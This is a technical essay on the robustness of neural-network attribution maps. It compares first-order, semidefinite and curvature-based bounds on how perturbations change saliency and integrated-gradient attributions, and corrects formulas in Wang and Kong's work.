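Wang and Kong state that Theorem 2 holds with equality at δ = (±ε, …, ±ε), and later that all 2^d corners are optimal. A corner reaches the bound only if features i and j move in the same direction whenever P_ij is positive and in opposite directions whenever it is negative. Some corner always satisfies this condition when there are two features, but it can fail with three, as in the example, where every pair would have to move in opposite directions. All corners reach the bound only if P is diagonal, because any nonzero off-diagonal entry makes some corners better than others.

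They also describe Theorem 2 as tighter than Corollary 1, arguing that P is "diagonal-dominated" and positive semidefinite, so its diagonal entries are close to its eigenvalues. The claim is true if P is exactly diagonal, because Σ|P_ij| is then the sum of the d eigenvalues, which cannot exceed d times the largest. The three-feature example contradicts the general claim, since Theorem 2 gives 0.600 and Corollary 1 gives 0.520. The P in that example is even diagonally dominant in the usual sense, since each diagonal entry is 6, which is as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

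For any diagonally dominant P, Σ|P_ij| is at most twice the sum of the diagonal, so Theorem 2's bound is at most √2 times Corollary 1's. The ratio gets close to that limit if the example is extended to more pixels by summing the squared differences over all pairs. Without diagonal dominance, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the ratio to the fourth root of d, about 7.4 for 3,072 features. Theorem 2's bound can also be smaller than Corollary 1's, by a factor of up to √d, or about 55 for the same number of features. Both bounds are valid under the linearity assumption, so it makes sense to compute both and use the smaller.

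Wang and Kong show heat maps of the Jacobian of IG as evidence of diagonal dominance, with an enlarged view of its first 100 rows and columns. A heat map is a poor way to judge a sum over 9.4 million entries. If every off-diagonal entry of P were 1/3,071 of the diagonal entries in absolute value, the matrix would look perfectly diagonal, but the off-diagonal entries would double Σ|P_ij|.

### A lower limit from random corners

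Suppose each feature moves up or down by ε according to an independent coin toss. For two different features, the product δ_iδ_j averages to zero, while δ_i² is always ε². The average of δᵀPδ over all corners is therefore ε² times the sum of the diagonal of P, which is the squared Frobenius norm of A. At least one corner must do as well as the average, so the true first-order maximum is at least

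ε‖A‖_F = ε√(σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

The bound depends on every singular value under an L-infinity limit, but only on the largest under an L2 limit. In the example, the lower limit is √18 × 0.1 = 0.424.

The stable rank of A is r = ‖A‖_F²/σ₁². It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it is large when many singular values are close to the largest. Dividing the bound in Corollary 1 by the lower limit gives √(d/r), so the bound is at most √(d/r) times the true maximum. The example has a stable rank of 2 and a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22.

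In the earlier case of 3,072 features with one singular value of 3 and all others equal to 1.5, the stable rank is about 769. Corollary 1 gives an upper bound of 166ε and the lower limit is 83ε, so the upper bound is at most twice the maximum. If the other singular values were zero, the lower limit would fall to 3ε but Corollary 1 would still give 166ε. The maximum would then depend on how v₁, the top right singular vector, is spread over the features. It would be 3ε if v₁ had a single nonzero entry, and 166ε if all its entries had the same size.

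Estimating the Frobenius norm takes little compute. Each random corner needs only one Jacobian-vector product, and the average squared length of the results estimates ε²‖A‖_F². A simple search can often find a better corner by computing Pδ and replacing δ with the corner whose signs match those of Pδ. This step never lowers δᵀPδ, because that function is convex, but the search may stop at a corner that is not the best.

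Theorem 2 requires more computation, because products with random vectors do not give the absolute values of individual entries. A program can compute each column of P as Aᵀ(Ae_i), where e_i is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, add up the absolute values of its entries, and discard the column. This avoids storing P but takes two matrix-vector products per feature, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 301,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

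### The difference on CIFAR-10

For IG, Theorem 2 turns out to be far smaller. One of the networks that Wang and Kong tested on CIFAR-10 combines TRADES, a training method for robust classification, with the integrated gradient regulariser (IGR), which encourages stable attributions. At ε = 0.1, its average L2 bound is 0.1692. Multiplying by √3072 gives about 9.4 for Corollary 1, while the average they report for Theorem 2 is 0.5236, smaller by a factor of 18. (Another of their tables lists this value under ε = 0.25, but their bounds for smaller boxes are proportional to ε and agree with 0.1.)

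A bound of 9.4 would be of little use because it is nearly three times the average length of an IG attribution on CIFAR-10. The bound in Theorem 2 can be this much smaller only if most singular values of A are far below the largest. A nearly diagonal Jacobian does not explain the gap by itself, because the two bounds are equal when P is diagonal with equal entries.

The two reported averages also limit how loose Theorem 2 can be. The box contains the L2 ball of radius ε, so the true first-order maximum is at least σ₁ε. For an image whose bounds equal the averages, this maximum lies between 0.169 and 0.524, so Theorem 2 is at most 3.1 times too large. The stable rank of A is then at most (0.5236/0.1692)², or about 10 out of a possible 3,072, because the squared Frobenius norm cannot exceed Σ|P_ij|. This low stable rank allows Corollary 1 to be so loose.

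Wang and Kong do not report Frobenius norms. If ε‖A‖_F were also close to 0.52, Theorem 2 would be nearly exact for this network. A much smaller value would not show whether the off-diagonal entries inflate the bound or whether their contributions add up at some corner of the L-infinity ball.

### The semidefinite relaxation

A third upper bound is never larger than either of these. Write a corner as εs, where s is a vector of signs, and let X = ssᵀ. The quantity to maximise, sᵀPs, equals the trace of PX, the sum of P_ijX_ij over all pairs. The matrix X has ones on its diagonal, is positive semidefinite and has rank 1. Dropping the rank condition leaves

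maximise trace(PX) over positive semidefinite X with X_ii = 1 for every i

This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time. If S is its optimal value, the bound on the change in attribution is ε√S. Each feature now has a unit vector instead of a sign, and X_ij is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for features i and j.

Two upper bounds on trace(PX) give the comparison with Wang and Kong's bounds. The trace of X is d, so trace(PX) is at most dλ₁, where λ₁ = σ₁² is the largest eigenvalue of P. This gives Corollary 1. No entry of X exceeds 1 in absolute value, so trace(PX) is also at most Σ|P_ij|, which gives Theorem 2.

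The table compares the bounds for three functions at ε = 0.1. The attribution is the saliency map in each case, and f is the three-feature example.

| Function | ε‖A‖_F | True maximum | Semidefinite bound | Corollary 1 | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(3x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.520 | 0.332 |
| f | 0.424 | 0.490 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.600 |
| f + ½x₄² | 0.436 | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.600 | 0.608 |

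In the second row, the semidefinite program does no better than Corollary 1. Its solution places three vectors at angles of 120 degrees, so every pair of features points partly in opposite directions, whereas at least two of any three signs must be equal. In the last row, the fourth feature has a smaller singular value of 1. Corollary 1 applies the full rate of 3 to this feature, and Theorem 2 still overestimates the contribution of the first three, but the semidefinite bound avoids both errors.

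Yurii Nesterov proved in 1998 that S is at most π/2 times the true maximum of sᵀPs. After taking square roots, the bound on the attribution is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the true first-order maximum. A survey of his work by Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, gives the short proof. It turns the optimal X back into signs by drawing random normal variables with X as their correlation matrix and keeping only their signs. The average product of two such signs is

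(2/π) arcsin(X_ij)

The power series of arcsin(u) begins with u and has only positive coefficients, so subtracting X from the matrix of arcsines leaves a positively weighted sum of entrywise powers of X. Each power is positive semidefinite, and so is the sum. Because P is also positive semidefinite, replacing the matrix of arcsines with X cannot increase the trace of the product with P. The average of sᵀPs is therefore at least (2/π)S, so some choice of signs s makes sᵀPs at least (2/π)S.

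The proof also gives a way to find damaging perturbations. In the three-feature example, the solution X yields three normal variables that sum to zero. They can't all have the same sign, so every draw gives one of the six worst corners.

Gasnikov and colleagues note that the constant π/2 is the best possible for this relaxation, because some matrices come arbitrarily close to it. *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem* (2021) gives a smaller constant when the number of features is limited. For three features, it is 1.2337, so the attribution bound is at most 1.11 times too large (1.06 times in the example). For 3,072 features, the guaranteed factor falls only from 1.253 to about 1.249.

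No other polynomial-time method could guarantee a better factor for every matrix. Gasnikov and colleagues present this limit as conditional on the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven hypothesis about which problems are hard to approximate. But according to *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies for Discrete and Continuous* (2025), Briët, Regev and Saket have since proved NP-hardness at the same threshold, which removes the need for the conjecture.

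### Uses in estimating Lipschitz constants

*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) uses this relaxation to bound the Lipschitz constant of networks with one hidden layer. This constant is the fastest rate at which a network's output can change anywhere in input space. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit has a slope of 0 or 1, depending on the input. If W contains the weights into the hidden layer and u those out of it, the gradient is Wᵀdiag(u)y, where y lists the slopes. Maximising its Euclidean length over all y is nearly the same problem as maximising the change in attribution over the box, except that the corners now stand for patterns of active units. Shifting and rescaling the slopes to run from −1 to 1 gives the same factor of √(π/2). Some patterns may not occur for any input, so even the exact maximum is only an upper bound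 on the true Lipschitz constant.

LipSDP, an earlier method from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), looks different but solves the dual of the same semidefinite program for such networks, so the two methods give the same value.

For L-infinity perturbations, the relevant measure of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This leads to the infinity-to-1 norm, which the semidefinite relaxation overestimates by a factor of at most 1.783. On a handwritten-digit network with 16 hidden units, Wang and colleagues checked every pattern of active units and found an exact maximum of 175.24. The relaxation gave 185.18, less than 6 per cent higher, while multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gave 578.54. The relaxation was much closer than its guarantee requires, although this result is for one small network and a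 different norm. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) reduces part of its calculation to the infinity-to-1 norm and offers a faster alternative, a linear-programming relaxation that takes linear time.

The infinity-to-2 norm of A also equals the largest sum of absolute entries that Aᵀu can have when u has length 1. For an attribution, Aᵀu is the gradient of a weighted sum of the scores, so the worst case corresponds to the weighted sum that responds most strongly when all features move together. *Two Proposals for Robust PCA using Semidefinite Programming* (2010) uses the relaxation in this form to look for directions in data that a few outliers cannot dominate, and gives the same factor of √(π/2). *Computational Aspects of the Trace Norm Contraction Coefficient* (2025) uses the matching hardness result for a problem about quantum channels.

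### The cost at image size

The semidefinite program for a CIFAR-10 image has a matrix variable with 3,072 rows and columns. Wang and colleagues report an average of 70.9 seconds per class for their network with 256 hidden units, where the matrix has 1,041 rows. If the time grows with the cube of the number of rows, as it does for standard matrix factorisations, a CIFAR-10 image would take about half an hour, and the 10,000 test images would take about seven months on one machine. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take nearly seven years. These rough estimates depend on the solver, but they suggest that the full program suits selected small images better than whole datasets.

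The dual problem offers a cheaper compromise. Choose any number τ_i for each feature, and let D be the diagonal matrix with these numbers on its diagonal. At a corner, every δ_i² equals ε² and ‖δ‖₂² equals dε², so

δᵀPδ = δᵀDδ + δᵀ(P − D)δ ≤ ε²[τ₁ + … + τ_d + d λ_max(P − D)]

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Setting every τ_i to zero gives Corollary 1. Setting each τ_i to the sum of the absolute values in row i of P gives a bound at least as good as Theorem 2, because no eigenvalue of P − D is then positive. The best choice of all gives the semidefinite bound. In the last row of the table, that choice is (9, 9, 9, 1), which sums to 28 and gives √28 × 0.1 = 0.529.

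A program can start from the better of Wang and Kong's two bounds and adjust the numbers for as long as time allows. Every intermediate choice gives a valid first-order bound, and evaluating it requires only products of A and Aᵀ with vectors. However, power iteration and the Lanczos algorithm approach λ_max from below, and the formula multiplies any shortfall by d, so with 3,072 features, an estimate that is 0.001 too low lowers the bracket by about 3. A guarantee therefore requires an upper bound on λ_max.

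## From Euclidean distance to cosine distance

A Euclidean bound T on the change in an attribution also limits the angle between the original and perturbed attributions. Wang and Kong make this conversion in Corollary 2, which works for any valid T, whether the perturbation is bounded in the L2 or the L-infinity norm.

### The tangent argument

Picture g(x) as an arrow from the origin. The new attribution ends somewhere in the ball of radius T around the arrow's tip. If T is smaller than ‖g(x)‖₂, the origin lies outside this ball, and the widest possible angle belongs to an arrow that just touches it. A tangent meets the radius at a right angle, so the origin, the tip and the point of contact form a right-angled triangle. Its hypotenuse is ‖g(x)‖₂, and the side opposite the angle θ is T. Therefore

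sin θ = T/‖g(x)‖₂

and, since cos θ = √(1 − sin²θ),

cosine distance ≤ 1 − √(1 − T²/‖g(x)‖₂²)

The three-feature function f has the saliency map g = (3, 0, −3) at x = (1, 0, −1), with length 4.243. For ε = 0.1 the L2 bound is T = 0.3, so the angle is at most 4.05 degrees (sine 0.0707) and the cosine distance at most 0.0025. The perturbation (0.036, −0.081, 0.046) reaches this angle. It also shortens the map slightly, because the point of contact is nearer to the origin than the tip of g. A perturbation that changes the map at right angles to g turns it by 4.04 degrees.

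For small angles, the cosine distance is close to T²/(2‖g(x)‖₂²), so halving the perturbation size divides the bound by four. Cosine distances near zero are hard to compare by eye, so Wang and Kong convert theirs to degrees.

### Short attributions

When T equals ‖g(x)‖₂, the ball touches the origin and the bound reaches 90 degrees. When T is larger, the ball contains the origin and vectors in every direction, so T no longer rules out any angle. The corollary excludes this case because the formula then contains the square root of a negative number.

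Inputs with small gradients lose the guarantee first. At x = (0.02, 0, −0.02), the saliency map of f is (0.06, 0, −0.06), with length 0.085, while T is still 0.3. The perturbation (−0.04, 0, 0.04) reverses the map, which gives the largest possible cosine distance, 2. The map moves only 0.17 in Euclidean distance, and the output is 0.0012 both before and after. A network can have gradients this small wherever its output is nearly flat, including at inputs it classifies with a large margin.

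Completeness limits how short an integrated gradients (IG) attribution can be. Its scores must sum to f(x) − f(a), so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its length is at least |f(x) − f(a)|/√d. If the logit rises by 10 between the black image and a CIFAR-10 image, the length is at least 0.18. This minimum is barely more than the average L2 bound of 0.1692 at ε = 0.1 for the network trained with TRADES and IGR, although most attributions are much longer.

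The corollary also gives a way to check published bounds, since T/sin θ should equal the length of the unperturbed attribution. For the same CIFAR-10 network, Wang and Kong's average L2 bounds (0.1692 and 3.84 degrees) give a length of 2.53, while their L-infinity bounds (0.5236 and 35.00 degrees) give 0.91. These lengths should be similar, because the unperturbed attribution does not depend on the norm that limits the perturbation. On the MNIST handwritten digits, both lengths are 1.24 for the network with standard adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. Averaging over images may explain part of the gap on CIFAR-10, but the lengths differ by a factor of nearly three, which makes the angular bounds there less trustworthy than the Euclidean ones.

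### The largest safe perturbation

Suppose a user tolerates a cosine distance of at most w, somewhere between 0 and 1. The corollary guarantees this if

√(1 − T²/‖g(x)‖₂²) ≥ 1 − w

Squaring both sides and solving for T gives T ≤ ‖g(x)‖₂ √(1 − (1 − w)²). With the first-order L2 bound T = σ₁ε, the largest safe perturbation size is

ε = ‖g(x)‖₂ √(1 − (1 − w)²) / σ₁

Wang and Kong arrive at a different formula. In the step before it, they write the cosine distance as 1 − √(1 − σ₁ε/‖g(x)‖₂²), where σ₁ε should be squared. Solving that expression gives

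ε = ‖g(x)‖₂² (1 − (1 − w)²) / σ₁

This cannot be right, because multiplying the logit by ten would multiply the permitted perturbation by ten. Rescaling the logit multiplies g and σ₁ by the same factor and leaves every angle unchanged, so it should not affect the permitted perturbation.

The published formula can give a limit that is too small or too large. In the running example with w = 0.0025, the correct limit is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.03, which is safe but needlessly strict. With w = 0.1, the correct limit is 0.62 and the formula gives 1.14. A perturbation of length 1.14 can produce a cosine distance of 0.41, about four times what the user tolerates. The formula's limit is too large whenever the tolerated Euclidean change, ‖g(x)‖₂ √(1 − (1 − w)²), exceeds 1.

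### Separating turning from stretching

Corollary 2 assumes that the largest change could point in any direction. However, a change along g only lengthens or shortens the attribution. Let u = g/‖g‖₂ be the attribution scaled to length 1. The part of Aδ at right angles to u is

Bδ, where B = (I − uuᵀ)A

and I is the identity matrix. To first order, the attribution turns by ‖Bδ‖₂/‖g‖₂ radians. If τ₁ is the largest singular value of B, no perturbation of length ε turns it by more than τ₁ε/‖g‖₂ in this approximation. Removing a component never lengthens a vector, so τ₁ is at most σ₁.

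The difference can be large. The function ½(3x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) has the saliency map (3, 0, 0) at (1, 0, 0), and its Hessian is diagonal with entries 3, 1 and 1. The Hessian stretches most along the map itself, so σ₁ is 3 but τ₁ is only 1. For ε = 0.1, Corollary 2 gives a bound of 5.74 degrees, while the sharper estimate is 1.91 degrees. The true maximum is 1.92 degrees, slightly more than the estimate, because a perturbation can also shorten the map, and the same sideways change turns a shorter map through a larger angle.

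An inequality that allows for this shortening is

tan θ ≤ τ₁ε / (‖g‖₂ − ‖Aᵀu‖₂ε)

as long as the denominator is positive. It holds whenever the attribution is linear in the ball, and gives 2.12 degrees here. In the running example it gives 4.35 degrees, worse than the 4.05 of Corollary 2, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller. The extra cost is slight: power iteration on B needs the same matrix-vector products as on A, plus a subtraction of the component along u in each.

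### Curvature and the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues

The inputs with the same output as x form a surface, called a level set, and the saliency map, which is the gradient, is perpendicular to it. When an input moves along the surface, its saliency map turns by the same angle as the surface tilts.

The principal curvatures measure this tilt. Each is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in one of d − 1 perpendicular directions. Up to sign, they are the eigenvalues of (I − uuᵀ)H(I − uuᵀ)/‖∇f‖₂ for directions along the surface. The matrix B applies the projection only on the left, so it also covers perturbations that cross from one level set to another. So τ₁/‖∇f‖₂ is at least as large as the largest absolute curvature at x.

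In the running example, f(x) is 3/2 times the squared distance of x from the line on which all three features are equal. The level set through (1, 0, −1) is therefore a cylinder of radius √2 around that line, with curvatures 1/√2 and 0. A step of 0.1 around the cylinder rotates the map by 0.1/√2 = 0.0707 radians, or 4.05 degrees.

The theorem that Dombrowski and colleagues prove extends this calculation from a point to a neighbourhood. It concerns the normalised gradient n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂ of a softplus network. Let S be the level set through an input p, and U the ball of radius ε around p. Suppose that the part of S inside U is connected and that the gradient there has length at least c > 0. Then, for every p₀ in that part of S,

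‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖₂ ≤ |λ_max| d_g(p, p₀) ≤ βC d_g(p, p₀)

Here λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere in that part of S, and β is the softplus parameter. The geodesic distance d_g is the length of the shortest path along the surface from p to p₀.

Each segment of the path turns the normal by at most its length times |λ_max|, and summing over the segments gives the first inequality. For the second, Dombrowski and colleagues bound the Frobenius norm of the Hessian by βC̃, where C̃ combines the norms of the weight matrices. Dividing by the smallest gradient length, c, gives C = C̃/c, so small gradients again loosen the bound.

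The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance. If the Euclidean distance is at most |λ_max| d_g = 0.0707, as on the cylinder, the cosine distance is at most 0.0707²/2 = 0.0025.

Unlike the first-order bounds, this theorem does not assume that the attribution is linear. But it covers only perturbations that keep the output exactly constant, and it does not bound d_g in terms of ε. On a strongly folded surface, two inputs that are close in Euclidean distance can be far apart along the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues use this as part of their explanation for why nearly identical images can have very different maps. The path must also stay inside U, where λ_max applies. Their main text defines d_g as the length of the shortest path anywhere on S, and only the proof adds this restriction.

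*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) drops the requirement of a constant output. It integrates the Hessian along a path and bounds the change in the unnormalised gradient using the Hessian's Frobenius norm. This bound is Euclidean, so the tangent argument is again used to convert it to an angle.

### Cosine distance and the order of the features

The case for cosine distance is that people use a heat map to see the relative importance of features, not the overall length of the attribution vector. The length does matter to someone who reads IG scores as amounts. If every score doubles, then by completeness the output is twice as far from its value at the baseline, but the cosine distance is zero.

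Researchers who attack attributions or defend them often measure Kendall's rank correlation instead. For two attributions g and g′, it is

τ = 2/(d(d − 1)) × Σ sign(g_i − g_j) sign(g′_i − g′_j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of features i < j. Without ties, this is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it ranges from −1 to 1. It changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based training.

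Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, propose cosine similarity as a substitute. Their example has three perturbed attributions with the same ℓ1 distance from the original but very different Kendall correlations with it. Of the three, those with higher Kendall correlations also have higher cosine similarities.

Their theorem concerns two vectors X and X′ and a random vector Y, all with nonnegative entries. If X can be turned into X′ through a series of steps that each swap two entries or shrink one, and no step increases the cosine similarity with Y, then the expected Kendall correlation with Y is at least as high for X as for X′.

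If swapping two entries of X lowers the cosine similarity with Y, the proof shows that τ falls for that Y, not only on average. The two entries must have been in the same order as their counterparts in Y, so the swap reverses a correctly ordered pair, and no other change it makes can raise the total. Shrinking an entry, however, can lower the cosine similarity and still correct a wrongly ordered pair, so the proof needs the average over Y. It also assumes that neither of the two entries of Y involved tends to be the larger, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

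The result is weak for a single image because it averages over possible values of Y, the unperturbed attribution, which is fixed and known for that image. Wang and Kong also assume that the chain exists. In simulations with up to ten features, they found one in at least 80 per cent of cases. Most importantly, the theorem only compares two perturbed attributions, and does not convert a bound on cosine distance into a bound on τ.

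The theorem's restriction to non-negative scores is less of a problem, because heat maps usually show absolute values. Taking absolute values cannot increase the Euclidean change and does not alter an attribution's length, so Corollary 2 still holds.

Two attributions can be separated by a small angle and still order the features very differently. The scores (5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 0) and (4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 0) are only 1.9 degrees apart, but the order of the top three features is reversed and τ is 0. Reordering the many unimportant pixels in an image has a similar effect. Suppose 100 of 3,072 features score 1 and the others score between 0 and 0.01. Shuffling the small scores at random rotates the attribution vector by at most about 3 degrees, but about 94 per cent of all pairs consist of two low-scoring features, so the expected τ is close to zero. Attributions can also have the same order but be separated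 by a large angle. The scores (4, 3, 2, 1) and (40, 3, 2, 1) are 38 degrees apart, and a heat map of the second would show little besides the first feature.

Experiments give mixed support. In the 2022 paper by Wang and Kong, adding a cosine-distance penalty to three robust training methods raised τ under attack in eight of nine comparisons. With TRADES, τ rose from 0.21 to 0.45 on MNIST, but only from 0.690 to 0.694 on CIFAR-10.

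In 2023, Wang and Kong reported that models with a higher τ tend to have a smaller upper bound on the angle. This is true of 38 of the 45 pairs of models that they tested on the same dataset. The model with the higher τ had the smaller angle under attack in only 24 of the 45 pairs, about what chance would give. Neither count is a reliable test, because the τ values are identical to those in the 2022 paper, which used different perturbation sizes, such as 0.3 instead of 0.05 on MNIST.

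A Euclidean bound can guarantee the order of some features directly. If the attribution changes by at most T, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 T, so any pair farther apart than that keeps its order. In the running example, adjacent scores (3, 0 and −3) are 3 apart and √2 T is 0.42, so the ranking cannot change.

The same argument guarantees little on CIFAR-10. With T = 0.1692, the order of two absolute scores is guaranteed only if they differ by more than 0.24, so at least one of them must exceed 0.24. In an attribution of length 3.47, the average that Wang and Kong report, at most 210 of the 3,072 scores can be that large. Pairs that include at least one of these scores make up at most 13 per cent of all pairs. An angular bound of a few degrees is therefore compatible with an almost complete reshuffling of the ranks.

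### Shifts of a few pixels

Rank correlation and cosine distance share the weakness of comparing scores only position by position. If an attribution consists of one bright pixel, moving that pixel one place to the left makes the new map orthogonal to the old one, as would moving it to the opposite corner. Most viewers would hardly notice the smaller move.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that such small shifts make attributions look more fragile than they are. The usual top-k measure is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top k. Their alternative counts a top pixel as preserved if it lies within a square window around a top pixel of the other map. For one photograph of a flower, the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues left only 14 per cent of the original top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000. With 5-by-5-pixel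 windows, 62 per cent of the old top pixels were near a new one, and 40 per cent of the new ones were near an old one. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 3-by-3 windows raised the average share of top pixels counted as preserved from near 40 per cent to above 90.

Larger windows can only raise the score, so a high value does not by itself show that the measure matches what people see. The problem is worst for a variant that first spreads the chosen pixels across the image. Windows of 7 by 7 pixels around 1,000 spread-out pixels can cover as many as 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, so two unrelated maps could score almost perfectly.

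Kamath and colleagues also showed survey participants a flower image and two attribution maps, one for the original image and one for a perturbed copy. They classed 70.37 per cent of the answers as agreeing with their measure and 29.63 per cent as agreeing with top-k. They counted an answer for top-k only if the participant preferred the original map, and for their own measure if the participant preferred the perturbed map or found the two the same. The survey therefore favours tolerance of small shifts, but it does not test any particular window.

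Their rank measures instead average each score over its window before comparing. Kamath and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases the L2 distance between two attributions, so a Euclidean bound T that is valid for the original maps is also valid for the smoothed ones.

Averaging also shortens the attribution, especially where positive and negative scores are adjacent, so the angular bound does not carry over as easily. Averaging (3, 0, −3) over windows of three, with zeros beyond the ends, gives (1, 0, −1), which has length 1.414. Keeping T = 0.3 would widen the bound from 4.05 to 12.2 degrees. Recomputing T from the Jacobian of the smoothed attribution, which is the averaging matrix times A, fixes this. The largest singular value of that Jacobian is 1 here, so T falls to 0.1 and the bound returns to 4.05 degrees.

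## How the network's Jacobians set the size of the bound

All the first-order bounds depend on the attribution Jacobian A at the input. For the saliency map, A is the input Hessian, and in a feedforward network the chain rule splits this Hessian into one term per layer. These terms show how the weights and the activation function determine A's largest singular value, and therefore which changes to the network would lower the bound.

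### The input Hessian as a sum over layers

Suppose layer l multiplies the output of the layer below by a weight matrix W_l and adds a constant vector to get z_l. It then applies the activation function φ to each entry. After L layers, the logit f is a weighted sum, with weights w, of the last layer's outputs. Let S_l be the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(z_l). The network Jacobian from the input to z_l is

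J_l = W_l S_(l−1) … W₂ S₁ W₁

and the gradient of the logit is

∇f = W₁ᵀ S₁ W₂ᵀ S₂ … W_Lᵀ S_L w

Only the slopes in this product depend on x, so the product rule gives one term for each S_l. A small step δ changes z_l by J_lδ, and therefore changes S_l by diag(φ″(z_l) ⊙ J_lδ). The factors to the left of S_l multiply to J_lᵀ. Those to the right multiply to q_l, the gradient of f with respect to the outputs of layer l. The change in the gradient due to layer l is then

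J_lᵀ diag(φ″(z_l) ⊙ J_lδ) q_l = J_lᵀ D_l J_l δ, with D_l = diag(φ″(z_l) ⊙ q_l)

Adding up the layers gives the Hessian:

H = J₁ᵀD₁J₁ + … + J_LᵀD_LJ_L

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, derive an equivalent sum for networks with several outputs.

For a vector v of length 1, vᵀJ_lᵀD_lJ_lv is at most ‖J_lv‖₂² times the largest absolute entry of D_l. The second derivative of softplus never exceeds β/4, so

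σ₁(H) ≤ (β/4) × Σ σ₁(J_l)² max|q_l|

where the sum runs over the layers and max|q_l| is the largest absolute entry of q_l. The singular values of the network Jacobians enter squared. If the slopes stay the same, doubling the first layer's weights doubles the gradient but quadruples this limit on the Hessian.

The bound can be far too high because the entries of D_l have the signs of q_l, so positive and negative terms can cancel, and because different layers may stretch different directions most. Skip connections and average pooling are linear and add no terms. Self-attention, the main operation in transformers, multiplies functions of the input by one another, which adds terms. Srinivas and colleagues leave self-attention out of their analysis.

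In a ReLU network, every D_l is zero except where some unit's input is exactly zero. When unit k of layer l switches on, the saliency map jumps by the k-th entry of q_l times the k-th row of J_l. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* represents these jumps by replacing φ″ with a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1.

### A network with one hidden layer

Consider the network

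f(x₁, x₂) = 2φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(x₁ − x₂)

at the input (0.55, 0.45), where the two hidden units receive 1 and 0.1. The rows of J₁ are (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are perpendicular and each has length √2, so the singular values of the Hessian are 4φ″(1) and 2φ″(0.1). The layerwise limit is (β/4) × 2 × 2, which equals β.

| β | σ₁ of the Hessian | Layerwise limit on σ₁ | First-order bound, ε = 0.1 | True maximum change |
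|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 3.93 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 100 | 0.0009 | 1.39 |

Raising β from 1 to 10 increases the singular value, but raising it to 100 nearly eliminates it. The area under φ″ is always 1, so a higher peak is narrower, and φ″ exceeds half its peak only within about 1.76/β of zero. At β = 100, the second unit's input of 0.1 is well outside this range, so the unit behaves almost linearly near that input. But a perturbation of length 0.1 can lower the input to −0.04 and switch the unit off, which changes the saliency map by about 1,500 times the first-order bound.

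A closer approximation of ReLU can therefore make the first-order bound both smaller and less reliable. The layerwise limit does not depend on x in this network, so the limit times ε stays above the true change in all three rows.

β is also hard to interpret without the weights. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* points out that φ with β = 10 equals one tenth of φ with β = 1 applied to ten times the input. Multiplying the weights into the hidden layer by ten and dividing those out of it by ten therefore compensates exactly for lowering β from 10 to 1. In the layerwise limit, σ₁(J₁)² rises a hundredfold while β and q₁ each fall tenfold. Training does not seem to produce this rescaling on its own. The paper's networks, trained from scratch, had similar weight norms of 30.0 with β = 10 and 27.8 with β = 1.

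### Attributions of the loss

Some researchers differentiate the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to label y. Let J now be the Jacobian of all k logits, p the vector of probabilities, and e_y the vector with 1 for label y and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(p − e_y). Differentiating both factors gives

H_loss = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ (p_c − e_yc) H_c

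where H_c is the Hessian of logit c, e_yc is the entry of e_y for label c, and the sum runs over the labels. The absolute weights on the logit Hessians add up to 2(1 − p_y), so the second term is small when the network is confident in label y.

The middle factor of the first term, diag(p) − ppᵀ, has a largest eigenvalue of at most 1/2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves this by noting that vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v is the variance of the entries of v when they occur with probabilities p. If v has length 1, any two of its entries differ by at most √2, and numbers in an interval of that width have a variance of at most (√2)²/4 = 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) extends the bound to other norms. The first term of the Hessian therefore has a largest singular value of at most σ₁(J)²/2.

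The factor equals 1/2 when two labels have probability 1/2 each, however many other labels there are. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) suggests a factor of about 2/k when the number of labels k is large, but this requires the probabilities to be nearly equal. Its more general argument limits the eigenvalue to the largest value of 2p_c(1 − p_c) over the labels, where p_c is the probability of label c. This limit is about 0.02 when the predicted label has probability 0.99.

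When a prediction is confident, the gradient shrinks along with the Hessian, so a small Hessian does not make the attribution's direction stable. Srinivas and colleagues found that average gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while the average ratio of the two differed by only 2.5 per cent for their standard network. They leave the reason open, but the loss formula suggests that both norms are smaller on training images because networks are usually more confident in the correct label there.

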